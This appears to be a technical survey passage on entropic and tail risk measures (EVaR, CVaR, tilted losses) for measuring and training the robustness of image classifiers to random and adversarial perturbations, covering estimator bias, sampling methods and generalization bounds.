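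A researcher can choose a tail fraction α, and the minimization then determines λ. For A at α = 5%, the minimizing λ is about 1.18 and the EVaR is 3.86.

The EVaR is also the highest expected loss that an adversary can achieve with a KL budget of log(1/α). This gives a short proof that CVaR never exceeds EVaR at the same α. CVaR's adversary can raise the density of any perturbation by a factor of at most 1/α, so log(q/r) is at most log(1/α) everywhere, and so is its average under q, which is KL(q‖r). EVaR's adversary can therefore use every distribution available to CVaR's adversary, and others as well. Against A at α = 5%, CVaR's adversary can put at most 20% of the probability on the bad region, while EVaR's adversary can put 77% there.

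The earlier bound on the expected largest of n random losses is R_λ + (1/λ) log n. Minimizing it over λ gives the EVaR at α = 1/n, so 1/α can be read as an attacker's number of random tries. For example, the EVaR at α = 10⁻⁶ is an upper bound on the largest loss an attacker can expect from a million random tries.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) notes that EVaR becomes risk-neutral as α tends to 1 and tends to the essential supremum as α tends to 0. It also calls EVaR the tightest upper bound on VaR and CVaR, which is true only among bounds derived from the Chernoff inequality, since CVaR is itself a tighter bound on VaR. Li and colleagues derive another bound on VaR, the tilted value-at-risk, from a sharper Chernoff inequality for nonnegative losses. For A at α = 5%, where the VaR is 0.1, this method gives a bound of 2.77 instead of 3.86, using only the fact that the loss is not negative.

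Fixing α instead of λ removes the dependence on the scale of the loss. If every loss doubles, the best λ halves and the EVaR doubles. This is one of the properties that make EVaR a coherent risk measure, as Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, explain. They also give its value for a normally distributed loss with mean m and standard deviation s:

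EVaR_α = m + s√(2 log(1/α))

For normally distributed losses with standard deviation s, the best λ is √(2 log(1/α))/s, so it is inversely proportional to s. The linear loss on a CIFAR-sized image is approximately normal, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.026. At α = 5%, its best λ is about 94 and its EVaR is 2.56. For A, the best λ at the same α is about 1.18.

Conversely, a fixed λ corresponds to α = exp(−KL(q_λ‖r)), which depends on the input. For A, α is 86% at λ = 0.5, 14% at λ = 1 and 1.1% at λ = 2. For B, α is 100% at every λ because q_λ always equals r.

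Li and colleagues show that minimizing EVaR over a model's parameters is equivalent to minimizing the tilted loss at a tilt set by α, but their result concerns a single distribution of losses over training examples. With perturbations, each input has its own loss distribution, so the average EVaR over a dataset involves a separate λ for every input, rather than one interpretable λ for the whole dataset, and each λ changes as the network learns.

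A shared λ is simpler but can give poor thresholds. At λ = 1.18 and α = 5%, the threshold for the linear loss is 5.04, which is above its maximum of 5. At λ = 94, the threshold for A is 4.98, which is almost its worst-case loss.

No finite tilt corresponds to the chosen α if the maximum loss has probability at least α under r, as it does for A when α is 1% or less. In that case, R_λ + (1/λ) log(1/α) approaches its lowest value only as λ → ∞. Even when a suitable λ exists, α is only an upper bound on the probability under r that the loss reaches the resulting value. For example, A's loss reaches 3.86 on 1% of perturbations, not 5%.

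### When the perturbation distribution is unknown

R_λ, the L^q norm, CVaR and EVaR all require a choice of r. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* replaces r with a set of distributions on the allowed perturbations. Its measure, NPPR, is the lowest probability of correct classification over this set. The paper proves that NPPR is at most the probabilistic robustness under any r in the set, and at least the worst-case robustness. If the set includes distributions concentrated on a single perturbation, NPPR equals the worst-case robustness.

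The result depends on the set of distributions instead of on one r. If the set holds every distribution within a KL divergence of log(1/α) from a reference r, then one minus NPPR at an input equals the EVaR of the 0–1 loss. The paper instead uses mixtures of up to 12 Gaussians, which require no reference distribution. For the main results, a small neural network sets the mixture for each image from the image's features and correct label. The method draws perturbations at low resolution, enlarges them to image size and limits the change to each pixel. It trains the mixture to reduce the classifier's score for the correct label relative to the highest-scoring wrong label.

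For an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 16/255, the estimated NPPR was 76.29%. The same network stayed correct under 97.21% of uniform perturbations, but AutoAttack fooled it on every image. These percentages cover only images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. For a PGD-trained ResNet-18, NPPR was 95.59%, compared with 99.84% for uniform noise and 51.53% for AutoAttack. Under mild motion blur, which the mixture did not model, the ordinary network was correct on only 73.65% of images, a weakness that testing with uniform noise alone would have done little to reveal.

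The paper describes these estimates as conservative, and they are lower than estimates from uniform or Gaussian noise. But a search for the most harmful distribution may miss worse ones and so overestimate the true minimum. The paper's results suggest that it does, since one estimate fell from 76.27% to 51.76% when the researchers removed the enlargement step and let the mixture vary individual pixels. They left this version out of the main experiments because it was unstable and required a lot of computation.

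Results for mixtures that can adapt to each image also suggest that the search was incomplete. The paper proves that the most harmful of these mixtures is at least as harmful as the most harmful mixture that stays the same for every image, so its estimate should be no higher. Yet with seven Gaussians, the estimate was 84.17% for mixtures that depended on the image and 73.25% for mixtures that did not. This also contradicts the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate.

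Fitting the mixture is also slow. The paper reports that evaluating ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about 4 seconds with a fitted mixture, compared with 30 for AutoAttack. But fitting the mixture took 50 epochs of about 69 seconds each, or nearly an hour.

An appendix compares NPPR with a normalized version of Rice and colleagues' L^q norm. On CIFAR-10, NPPR is 0.76, while the normalized norm rises from 0.18 at q = 1 to 0.91 at q = 1,000. The numbers are hard to compare because a higher NPPR is better and a higher loss norm is worse. Raising q gives high losses more influence while the distribution r stays fixed, whereas NPPR changes the distribution and counts every error equally.

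## Estimating the risk from sampled perturbations

For classifier A, R_λ follows exactly from the probability of the bad region. Nobody knows that probability for a real network, so a researcher has to evaluate the loss at sampled perturbations. The plug-in estimator uses m independent draws δ₁, …, δₘ from r and replaces the expectation with their mean:

R̂_m = (1/λ) log[ (1/m) Σᵢ exp(λℓ(δᵢ)) ]

The estimate converges to R_λ as m grows. For any finite m it is too low on average, and for classifiers with rare failures it can be far too low.

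### The bias of the plug-in estimator

Let w = exp(λℓ(δ)), and let w̄ be the mean of the m sampled values of w. The expectation of w̄ is exactly E_r[w]. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

E[R̂_m] = (1/λ) E[log w̄] ≤ (1/λ) log E[w̄] = R_λ

The inequality is strict unless the loss is constant under r, as it is for classifier B. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) calls this an optimistic bias because it makes the risk look lower than it is.

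With a single draw, the logarithm undoes the exponential and R̂₁ is the loss at that draw, so its expectation is the average loss for any λ. More draws never lower the expected estimate, again by Jensen's inequality, because the mean of m + 1 values is the average of the m + 1 means that each leave one value out. The expected estimate therefore rises from the average loss at m = 1 toward R_λ as m grows. A researcher who trains with one random perturbation per input minimizes the average adversarial risk, even if λ is set to a large value.

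To find the size of the bias, write w̄ = E_r[w](1 + X). The relative error X has mean zero and variance (D − 1)/m, where

D = E_r[exp(2λℓ)] / E_r[exp(λℓ)]²

When X is small, log(1 + X) is approximately X − X²/2. Taking expectations gives the leading terms

E[R̂_m] − R_λ ≈ −(D − 1)/(2λm)

Var(R̂_m) ≈ (D − 1)/(λ²m)

The ratio m/D is the effective sample size. It equals m when the loss is constant and shrinks as a few perturbations come to dominate the sum. For classifier A at λ = 1, D is 221.5/2.578², or 33.3, so a hundred draws have an effective sample size of 3. The leading term of the bias is about −16/m.

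The table compares this approximation with exact calculations for A, whose true risk at λ = 1 is 0.947.

| Draws m | Chance that every draw misses the bad region | Mean of R̂_m | Approximate mean, 0.947 − 16.2/m | Standard deviation of R̂_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.149 | −15.2 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.357 | −0.67 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.18 |

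The approximation is useless at ten draws, where it gives a mean estimate below A's lowest loss. At a hundred draws it happens to match the actual mean, but few individual estimates are close to that mean. In 37% of samples of this size the estimate is exactly 0.1, and a single draw from the bad region raises it to 0.947.

Researchers often compute the effective sample size from the sample itself, as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². This value can be high even when the risk estimate is poor. If ten draws all miss A's bad region, their weights are equal and the formula gives 10, the highest possible value, although the estimate is only about a tenth of the true risk.

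Averaging over a dataset reduces the random error but leaves the bias. For 10,000 inputs that all behave like A, with 100 independent draws each, the average estimate has a standard deviation of 0.006 but is still 0.161 too low. A confidence interval computed from the spread across inputs would be narrow and would miss the true risk.

The bias can be much worse in high dimensions. Since log D = 2λ(R_{2λ} − R_λ), the ratio D depends on how fast the risk rises with the tilt. The earlier linear loss on a CIFAR-sized image ranges from 0 to 5, and its D is about 870 at λ = 100 and about 10²⁵⁶ at λ = 1,000. A thousand random draws will rarely include a loss above 2.6, but R_λ at λ = 1,000 is 2.83, and no feasible number of draws from r would close that gap.

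### Guarantees in one direction

Large overestimates are unlikely, for any number of draws. If R̂_m exceeds R_λ by t, then w̄ is at least exp(λt) times its expectation. By Markov's inequality,

P(R̂_m ≥ R_λ + t) ≤ exp(−λt)

With 95% confidence, R_λ is at least R̂_m − (log 20)/λ, even if the loss is unbounded. A researcher can use this lower bound to conclude that a risk is high. At λ = 1 the margin is 3.0, which is too wide to be of much use for one input.

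Averaging over N inputs shrinks the margin in proportion to 1/N if the draws for different inputs are independent. For each input, the expectation of exp(λ(R̂_m − R_λ)) is 1, so the expectation of the product over inputs is also 1. By Markov's inequality, the average estimate then exceeds the average risk by t or more with probability at most exp(−λNt). For 10,000 test images at λ = 1, the average estimate exceeds the average risk by less than 0.0003 with at least 95% probability.

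No similar guarantee holds in the other direction without further assumptions. If a hundred draws all have a loss of 0.1, then at 95% confidence a bad region could still have probability up to 2.95%, and the draws contain no information about the loss there. At λ = 1, R_λ could be as high as 1.70 if the maximum loss is 5, or 6.48 if it is 10. Above 10, each extra unit of maximum loss raises this upper bound by about one.

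A known maximum M makes a guarantee possible. For losses between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

E_r[w] ≤ w̄ + (exp(λM) − 1) √(log(1/α)/(2m))

Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ turns this into an upper bound on R_λ. For A, reducing the last term to a tenth of E_r[w] at 95% confidence takes about 490,000 draws, although about one draw in a hundred lands in A's bad region. Cross-entropy has no maximum, but a researcher can impose one by preventing the classifier from giving any label a probability below some floor. A floor of 1% caps the loss at 4.6. Pautov and colleagues' exponential bound starts from a change in predicted probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so it needs no artificial cap.

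### How training can exploit few draws

The plug-in estimate is biased low, most of all for classifiers with rare, severe failures. Training can therefore lower the sampled objective by making failures rarer and more severe. A bias that was the same for every classifier would not affect training.

Consider a classifier with a loss of 0.1 on 99.9% of perturbations and 10 on the rest. Its risk at λ = 1 is 3.14, compared with 0.2 for classifier B. But its expected plug-in estimate from ten draws is 0.176, so a researcher who minimizes that estimate would prefer this classifier to B, even with fresh perturbations at every step and unlimited training time. Reusing the same ten perturbations is worse, because the network can learn to have a low loss at those particular points.

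The plug-in gradient approximates the average gradient under q_λ by weighting each draw's gradient by wᵢ divided by the sum of the weights. For A at λ = 1, the bad region should have 57.6% of the weight, but on average it gets 9% with ten draws, 41% with a hundred and 56% with a thousand.

*Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) writes the exact gradient as a ratio of two expectations. Random draws give unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator, but the ratio of these estimates is generally biased.

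The simplest way to reduce the bias is to use more draws as training proceeds. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) uses k draws at step k, with a step size of 1/√k, to minimize the entropic risk of an investment portfolio. Early steps need little computation but are inaccurate, and the bias shrinks as k grows. The experiment's 500 steps require 125,250 draws in total. For a network that processes tens of thousands of images, each with its own perturbations, this growth soon demands too much computation.

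### Overflow

Large tilts also cause numerical overflow. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that at a temperature of 0.01, or λ = 100, the exponential overflows once the loss reaches about 7.1 in double precision or 0.89 in single precision. Subtracting the largest sampled loss M̂ before exponentiating prevents this but leaves R̂_m unchanged, so the bias and variance remain.

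The sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, so R̂_m lies between M̂ − (log m)/λ and M̂. At λ = 100 with ten draws, the estimate is within 0.023 of the largest sampled loss. When λ is large, the plug-in estimator nearly equals the largest of the m sampled losses, and raising λ further without more draws barely changes it.

### Drawing perturbations from the tilted distribution

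If δ comes from q_λ instead of r, the loss gradient at δ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of R_λ, because the estimate contains no ratio or logarithm that would cause bias. The difficulty is then in sampling from q_λ.

Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses Langevin dynamics to produce approximate draws. Wang starts from the penalized form of the Sinkhorn problem, in which r is Gaussian noise with some variance v in each coordinate and the tilt is fixed. With step size s, each Langevin step is

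δ ← δ + s(λv∇ℓ(δ) − δ) + √(2sv) × (standard Gaussian noise)

where the gradient is with respect to the perturbation. The first term raises the loss, the second pulls δ back toward the original image, and the noise keeps the draws spread out. Without the noise, this is gradient ascent on the loss minus a penalty on distance.

The double-loop version of the method runs many Langevin steps for one training example, updates the network with the gradient at the final δ, then moves to another random example. Wang proves that it finds a point where the root-mean-square gradient is at most ϱ using on the order of ϱ⁻⁶ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This takes about ϱ⁻⁴ network updates, each with about ϱ⁻² Langevin steps.

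The proof assumes a log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees that Langevin dynamics approaches q_λ at a rate set by a constant α. If the Gaussian is narrow enough to make log q_λ strongly concave, α is reasonably large. Otherwise, for a loss that varies by less than B, Wang's guaranteed value of α is exp(−4λB)/v. The bound on the number of Langevin steps grows like 1/α³, so it contains a factor of exp(12λB), which is about 10²⁶ when λ = 1 and B = 5. A second sufficient condition requires a bounded gradient instead of a bounded loss, which is better suited to losses such as cross-entropy, but the constant it gives can also be exponentially small. Sampling perturbations may be much easier for real networks, but the theorem does not show this.

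The single-loop version keeps a set of perturbations for every training example and moves them by one Langevin step whenever that example comes up, so it doesn't start each search from scratch. The paper's introduction gives the algorithm's rate as ϱ⁻⁴, but the rate proved in the theorem is ϱ⁻⁶ × n/|I|, where n is the number of training examples and |I| the number updated at each step. The theorem's parameter choices show that this rate counts steps. Each step updates |I| examples, so the total work grows like nϱ⁻⁶, which in theory makes the single loop slower than the double loop. The theorem also assumes infinitely many perturbations per example, and Wang thinks the rate can probably be improved.

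The paper describes the training objective as the expected loss under q_λ, without the KL penalty. The gradient of that quantity includes an extra term, λ times the covariance of ℓ and ∇ℓ under q_λ. The algorithm follows the gradient without this term, which is the gradient of R_λ.

Wang tested the single-loop algorithm with finitely many perturbations on small convolutional networks and compared it with Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization, which uses the same penalty on distance but no noise. On MNIST, the Langevin-trained networks misclassified fewer images at every strength of a gradient attack with limited Euclidean length. A variance of v = 0.1 worked best against weak attacks and v = 1 against stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, v = 0.01 already improved on the comparison method, but v = 1 reduced clean accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, which suggests that the choice of noise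 can matter more than the choice of sampler.

### Path sampling

A sampler for the tilted distribution gives gradients directly, but estimating R_λ itself takes one more step, because R_λ is the average of the expected losses under all tilts from 0 to λ. We can draw a tilt s uniformly between 0 and λ, then draw a perturbation from q_s and compute its loss. The expected value of that loss is exactly R_λ, so the mean of many such losses is an unbiased estimate.

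For A at λ = 1, the variance of this estimate is 3.4/m, compared with about 32/m for the plug-in estimator at large m. Path sampling would need roughly a tenth as many draws for the same variance, but this doesn't count the computation needed to draw from each q_s.

Rice and colleagues developed the method for the L^q norm, where log ℓ replaces ℓ. The estimate is then the geometric mean of the sampled losses. Their algorithm starts with a random perturbation and raises the exponent t from 0 to q in equal steps. At each step, a Markov chain continues from the previous perturbation and targets the density proportional to r × ℓ^t. Starting at t = 0 makes the first target easy to sample, and each later target differs only slightly from the one before.

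For pixel changes the chain is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the perturbation as a moving particle:

1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Follow its motion for a fixed number of small steps, with the loss gradient pushing it toward higher losses. If a coordinate crosses the limit on pixel changes, reflect it back inside and reverse its momentum.
3. Accept or reject the new position with a probability that corrects for the error of taking finite steps.

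Flips, rotations, rescaling and crops have no usable gradient, so for these the chain proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one.

The table compares plain sampling with path sampling at q = 1,000. The last column gives the highest losses that Rice and colleagues found.

| Network and perturbation | Plain sampling | Path sampling | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, pixel changes | 0.268 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
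| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, pixel changes | 1.216 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training, pixel changes | 0.761 | 0.796 | 1.411 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, spatial changes | 3.865 | 4.889 | 5.625 |

For pixel changes, plain sampling and path sampling each used 2,000 network evaluations per image on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. For spatial changes, both used 500 samples, but path sampling took 20 chain steps for each sample, so the comparison was less even. The gap between the two methods is smallest for the PGD-trained network, whose loss varies little across perturbations. At q = 1, they agree to three decimal places on every network tested with pixel changes.

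Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimate as the more accurate one. The one-sided guarantee partly supports this, because at q = 1,000 plain sampling has less than a one in 20,000 chance of overestimating an image's norm by more than 1%. Path sampling has no such guarantee, since a chain that has not reached its target distribution could make the estimate too high or too low.

They also trained MNIST networks on both estimates, with 50 plain draws or 25 chain samples of two motion steps each. At q = 1,000, the PGD loss was 1.646 with path sampling and 3.488 with plain sampling. At q = 10, path sampling gave the higher loss, 5.012 compared with 3.722. Plain sampling gave almost the same loss at q = 100 (3.492) as at q = 1,000, as one would expect from 50 draws, because both objectives are then within 4% of the largest sampled loss.

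The computation needed for path sampling in training scales with the number of samples times the number of motion steps, and the step size and momentum need careful tuning.

### Multilevel gradients

Multilevel Monte Carlo keeps the draws from r and removes most of the bias by occasionally using a large sample. Wang, Gao and Xie estimate the gradient for one training example as follows, with a maximum level L:

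1. Choose a level j between 0 and L, with probability proportional to 2⁻ʲ.
2. Draw 2ʲ perturbations from r and compute the plug-in gradient from all of them.
3. If j is above 0, subtract the average of the two plug-in gradients computed from each half of the sample.
4. Divide the result by the probability of choosing level j.

The half-sample gradients at level j have the same expectation as the full-sample gradient at level j − 1. Adding the expectations for all levels therefore cancels everything except that of the plug-in gradient with 2ᴸ draws. The estimator has the same bias as that plug-in gradient, but uses only about (L + 1)/2 draws on average. With L = 10, that is about 5.5 draws instead of 1,024.

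The same scheme can estimate the risk itself. For 10,000 inputs that behave like A at λ = 1, the true value is 0.947. Six plain draws per input give an average estimate of about 0.285, while the multilevel scheme with L = 10 gives about 0.931 with slightly less computation. A single multilevel estimate has a standard deviation of about 5.7, so it is useless for one input, but averaging over the 10,000 inputs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06.

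This explains the difference in convergence rates. Training a model to within δ of the best possible risk with plain stochastic gradients takes about δ⁻² steps to average out the noise and about 1/δ draws per step to control the bias. For losses convex in the model's parameters, Wang, Gao and Xie prove that the total computation is of order δ⁻³ for plain gradients and δ⁻² for multilevel gradients, up to logarithms. Their *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* also reaches order δ⁻² with biased gradients.

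The convex theorem makes two further assumptions about the loss across perturbations. One limits how unequal the sample weights can be, which for KL divergence means bounding D. If we know only that the loss lies between 0 and B, D can be as large as about exp(λB)/4. *LongTails* (2026) lists bounds for a similar problem that also contain a limit on this ratio.

The other assumption requires the inverse of the loss's cumulative distribution function to be Lipschitz. This means the losses must have no gaps and their density must stay above some positive number all the way to the maximum. This assumption fails in many high-dimensional problems, although Wang, Gao and Xie call the assumptions relatively mild. Classifier A violates it because no perturbation has a loss between 0.1 and 5. A linear loss on a box violates it when two or more coordinates affect the loss, because the density falls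 to zero at the maximum. The density also falls to zero there for a smooth loss with a single ordinary peak inside a ball of more than two dimensions.

The second theorem covers neural networks because it allows non-convex losses, but it applies only to the KL penalty. It requires the loss to lie between 0 and B and to be smooth and Lipschitz in the parameters. The multilevel method then finds an ε-stationary point, where the root-mean-square gradient is at most ε, using computation of order ε⁻⁴ up to logarithmic factors. This point need not be close to the best possible network.

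That rate omits constants that grow exponentially with λ. The supporting lemma bounds the plug-in bias with m draws by exp(2λB)/(2λm), and its bound on the squared size of the multilevel corrections contains exp(4λB). For B = 5, exp(4λB) is about 5 × 10⁸ at λ = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at λ = 2. These bounds can be very loose. For A at λ = 1, the lemma limits the bias to about 11,000/m, while the leading term is 16/m. But a result that covers every bounded loss must include some exponential growth, since for each λ there is a loss with D near exp(λB)/4.

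### Replacing the exponential

Gladin and colleagues change the objective slightly so that ordinary stochastic gradients become unbiased. They start from the formula that writes R_λ as a minimum over a number μ, with the expectation outside any logarithm, and replace the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. In the notation for perturbations, their approximation is

inf over μ of { μ − 1/λ + (1/(λc)) E_r[log(1 + c exp(λ(ℓ − μ)))] }

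where c is a small positive number. When c exp(λ(ℓ − μ)) is small, the new function is close to the exponential. For much higher losses, it rises in a nearly straight line. As a result, no perturbation can have more than 1/c times its original density in the gradient. The corresponding adversary has a penalty that Gladin and colleagues call the safe KL divergence, which combines a KL-like cost with CVaR's cap on density.

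One draw now gives an unbiased gradient for both μ and the network's parameters. Any remaining bias comes from c and does not depend on the number of draws. The approximation never exceeds R_λ, and for c ≤ 1/(4D) it falls short by at most

(c/λ)(4D − 1/2)

This error therefore depends on the same ratio D as the plug-in bias. For A at λ = 1 and c = 0.001, the bound allows an error of 0.13, but the approximation gives 0.931, only 0.017 below R₁. Lowering c further would reduce the error but weaken the cap on the weights, so the gradients could become noisier. The approximation preserves convexity and, for a loss bounded below, smoothness as long as μ stays below a fixed limit, so standard convergence results for stochastic gradient descent can apply to the modified objective.

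One test fitted a linear model to 20,640 California housing records, using a squared error tilted over training examples. The comparison method used plug-in gradients from random batches. With batches of ten, it diverged unless the step size was very small, and it nearly matched the new method only with batches of 1,000. The new method performed about equally well at every batch size.

A second test trained a network on MNIST with 25% of the labels corrupted. The comparison method dropped the logarithm and minimized the average exponential, which also gives unbiased gradients. It needed a step size one-tenth of the new method's to avoid overflow, converged more slowly, and still failed numerically in one of ten runs.

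Both tests involve one logarithm over the whole training set, and so one μ. The log-exponential risk takes a separate logarithm for each input, so a training program would have to store or predict a separate μ for each. The logarithms can't simply be dropped, because minimizing the average exponential pools all inputs. Gladin and colleagues note that their approximation could also apply to Sinkhorn robust optimization, whose objective has one logarithm per input, but they did not test it there.

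## Learning from a finite training set

The log-exponential risk takes the logarithm separately for each input. Taking it once over the whole dataset gives an almost identical formula but a different objective. This second objective puts extra weight on hard training examples as well as on harmful perturbations, and it can take far more data to estimate. Papers use names such as "tilted loss" and "entropic risk" for both objectives.

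### One logarithm per input or one for all

The two objectives are

per-input risk = E_(x,y)[ (1/λ) log E_r[exp(λℓ)] ]

joint risk = (1/λ) log E_(x,y)[ E_r[exp(λℓ)] ]

The per-input risk is the log-exponential risk of the earlier sections. The joint risk is never smaller. For one input, E_r[exp(λℓ)] equals exp(λR_λ), so

joint risk = (1/λ) log E_(x,y)[exp(λR_λ)]

The exponential is convex, so by Jensen's inequality E[exp(λR_λ)] is at least exp(λE[R_λ]). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

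joint risk ≥ E_(x,y)[R_λ] = per-input risk

The two are equal only if R_λ is the same for almost every input.

The joint risk is therefore a log-exponential risk in which inputs take the place of perturbations and R_λ takes the place of the loss. The variational identity applies again:

joint risk = sup over p { E_p[R_λ] − (1/λ) KL(p‖D) }

Here D is the distribution of labelled inputs, and p is any distribution over them. The adversary can now make hard inputs more common, with the same penalty per unit of KL divergence as for perturbations. Requiring p to equal D gives the per-input risk.

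For small λ, the per-input risk is approximately the mean loss plus λ/2 times the average variance of the loss across perturbations of the same input. The joint risk also adds λ/2 times the variance of the mean loss from one input to another. If a classifier's loss never changes under perturbation but differs between images, only the joint risk penalizes that variation.

The gradients differ in the same way. In the per-input form, every training example has weight 1/n, where n is the number of examples, and λ only affects how that weight is divided among the example's perturbations. In the joint form, an example's total weight is proportional to exp(λR_λ). At λ = 2, an example with R_λ = 3.5 has about 400 times the weight of one with R_λ = 0.5.

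Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, define a more general objective that contains both forms. They sort training examples into groups and use one tilt within groups and another between them. If each input is a group and its perturbations are the members, their formula becomes

(1/t) log E_(x,y)[exp(tR_λ)]

Setting t = λ gives the joint risk, and letting t go to zero gives the per-input risk. Values in between give hard inputs some extra weight. A negative t would give less weight to inputs with a high R_λ, while a positive λ would still emphasize the most harmful perturbations of each input.

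### Tilting over training examples

Most of the work by Li and colleagues uses a single tilt and no perturbations. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over the training examples. Tilted empirical risk minimization (TERM) instead minimizes

(1/t) log[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(tℓᵢ) ]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example. As t goes to zero, this becomes ordinary training.

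Suppose we summarize the values 0, 0, 0 and 10 by one number, with squared error as the loss. Ordinary training gives the mean, 2.5. A tilt of 0.1 gives about 4.5, close to the midpoint of 5 that minimizes the largest error. A tilt of −0.1 gives almost exactly 0, because the value 10 has very little weight.

Whether the 10 should get that weight depends on why it is there. If it is a correct measurement from a small group that a model would otherwise fit poorly, a positive tilt helps. For generalized linear models, Li and colleagues prove that as t increases from zero, the best model's largest training loss never increases and its average training loss never decreases.

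If the 10 is a recording error, a negative tilt is better. To test this, Li and colleagues trained models to predict the activity of chemical compounds after replacing some of the training targets with random numbers. The table gives the root-mean-square error on clean test data. The last column gives the error of a model trained only on the uncorrupted examples, which a researcher could not identify in practice.

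| Share of targets replaced | Ordinary training | Tilt of −2 | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.87 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 40% | 2.83 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 80% | 4.74 | 1.68 | 1.04 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. With 40% noise, accuracy was 76.8% for the tilted loss, 71.9% for ordinary training and 82.0% for training on only the clean examples. With 20% noise, an existing method for noisy data did slightly better than the tilted loss (80.5% compared with 79.5%).

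The corruption in these experiments is random, and Li and colleagues leave adversarial robustness to future work. Robey and colleagues nevertheless credit them with the per-input formula, which applies the tilt to perturbations. The algebra is the same, but none of the results above concern perturbed inputs. A reader who sees "TERM" in a comparison of robust classifiers therefore has to check whether the method tilts over training examples or perturbations.

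### Mislabeled examples

Mislabeled data make the joint form risky because a good classifier should have a high loss on a wrong label. Suppose 1% of the training labels are wrong, and a classifier has loss 5 on those examples and 0.1 on the others, whatever the perturbation. These are classifier A's losses, spread over examples instead of perturbations, so at λ = 1 the mislabeled 1% has 57.6% of the weight in the joint gradient, compared with 1% in the per-input gradient.

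To see how this changes the trained classifier, consider a ten-class problem in which the wrong labels are random. Suppose the classifier gives an image's true class probability p, divides the rest equally among the other nine classes and cannot tell which examples have wrong labels. If perturbations do not affect the loss, the per-input risk is the ordinary average cross-entropy at every λ, and its minimum is at p = 99%. The joint risk is lowest when

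p/(1 − p) = (99/9^λ)^(1/(λ+1))

This gives p = 77% at λ = 1, 52% at λ = 2 and 17% at λ = 10. The classifier still ranks the true class first, but its probabilities become almost useless because the joint risk penalizes confidence so heavily on the few mislabeled examples. A large network might memorize the wrong labels instead, and the joint risk would reward that more than the average loss does.

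In the per-input form, a mislabeled example keeps its ordinary weight, so it does not gain influence because its label is wrong. The wrong label still affects training, and the per-input form emphasizes the perturbations that look least like the wrong class. The joint form is more attractive when the labels are reliable and the classifier must get the hard examples right, such as images of a rare disease.

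### Sampling error for one classifier

The position of the logarithm also affects how closely the risk on a training set matches the risk on new data. Suppose the loss is always between 0 and F, the n training examples are independent draws from D, and the classifier does not depend on them. Suppose also that the average over perturbations is exact, so there is no bias from sampling too few of them.

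Because R_λ is an average of losses in a generalized sense, it also lies between 0 and F. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean of bounded numbers can stray, then applies directly. With probability at least 1 − β,

per-input risk ≤ (training average of R_λ) + F √(log(1/β)/(2n))

The tilt λ does not appear in the margin. This is the same margin as for the ordinary average loss.

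For the joint risk, the quantity to average is exp(λR_λ), which lies between 1 and e^(λF). Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of (e^(λF) − 1)√(log(1/β)/(2n)) for its mean. The logarithm has a slope of at most 1 for numbers above 1, so taking logarithms cannot enlarge the margin. Dividing by λ gives

joint risk ≤ (training estimate) + ((e^(λF) − 1)/λ) √(log(1/β)/(2n))

Take F = 5, λ = 1, β = 0.05 and n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The margin is then about 0.027 for the per-input risk and 0.81 for the joint risk. Reducing the joint margin to 0.027 would require about 43 million examples. At λ = 2 the joint margin is 60, although the risk cannot exceed 5.

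For many datasets, the difference is smaller than the argument implies. If R_λ is 5 for 1% of inputs and 0.1 for the others, the training estimate at λ = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.0022 for the per-input risk and 0.025 for the joint risk. These differ by a factor of about 12, compared with about 30 for the margins.

A better proof could not remove the exponential dependence entirely. Suppose one input in 50,000 has loss 5 under every perturbation and all others have loss zero. At λ = 3, the joint risk is 1.40. About 37% of training sets with 50,000 examples contain none of the bad inputs, and on those sets the estimated joint risk is zero. The per-input risk is only 0.0001, so missing the bad inputs changes its estimate very little.

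The per-input form has a similar difficulty with rare perturbations, but a computer can draw more perturbations of an existing image, whereas the joint form requires collecting and labeling more images.

### Bounds that hold for every classifier

These margins do not apply to a classifier chosen because it did well on the same training data. Among many classifiers, some will by chance look better on that data than they are, and training tends to select them. A guarantee for the trained classifier usually comes from a bound that holds for all candidates at once.

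If each of N candidates fixed in advance has a failure probability of β/N, the probability that any of them fails is at most β. This replaces log(1/β) with log(N/β). With the earlier numbers, a thousand candidates raise the per-input margin only from 0.027 to 0.050. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, which raises the margin to about 74. That is useless because the loss cannot exceed 5.

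A less wasteful method groups similar classifiers. Suppose two classifiers' losses differ by at most ε at every perturbation of an input. Raising every loss by ε raises R_λ by exactly ε, so their values of R_λ also differ by at most ε. The bound then needs only a set of representative classifiers such that every candidate is close to one of them. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number, which can be much smaller than the number of candidates. Grouping also works for the joint risk, but each representative still has the larger, exponential margin.

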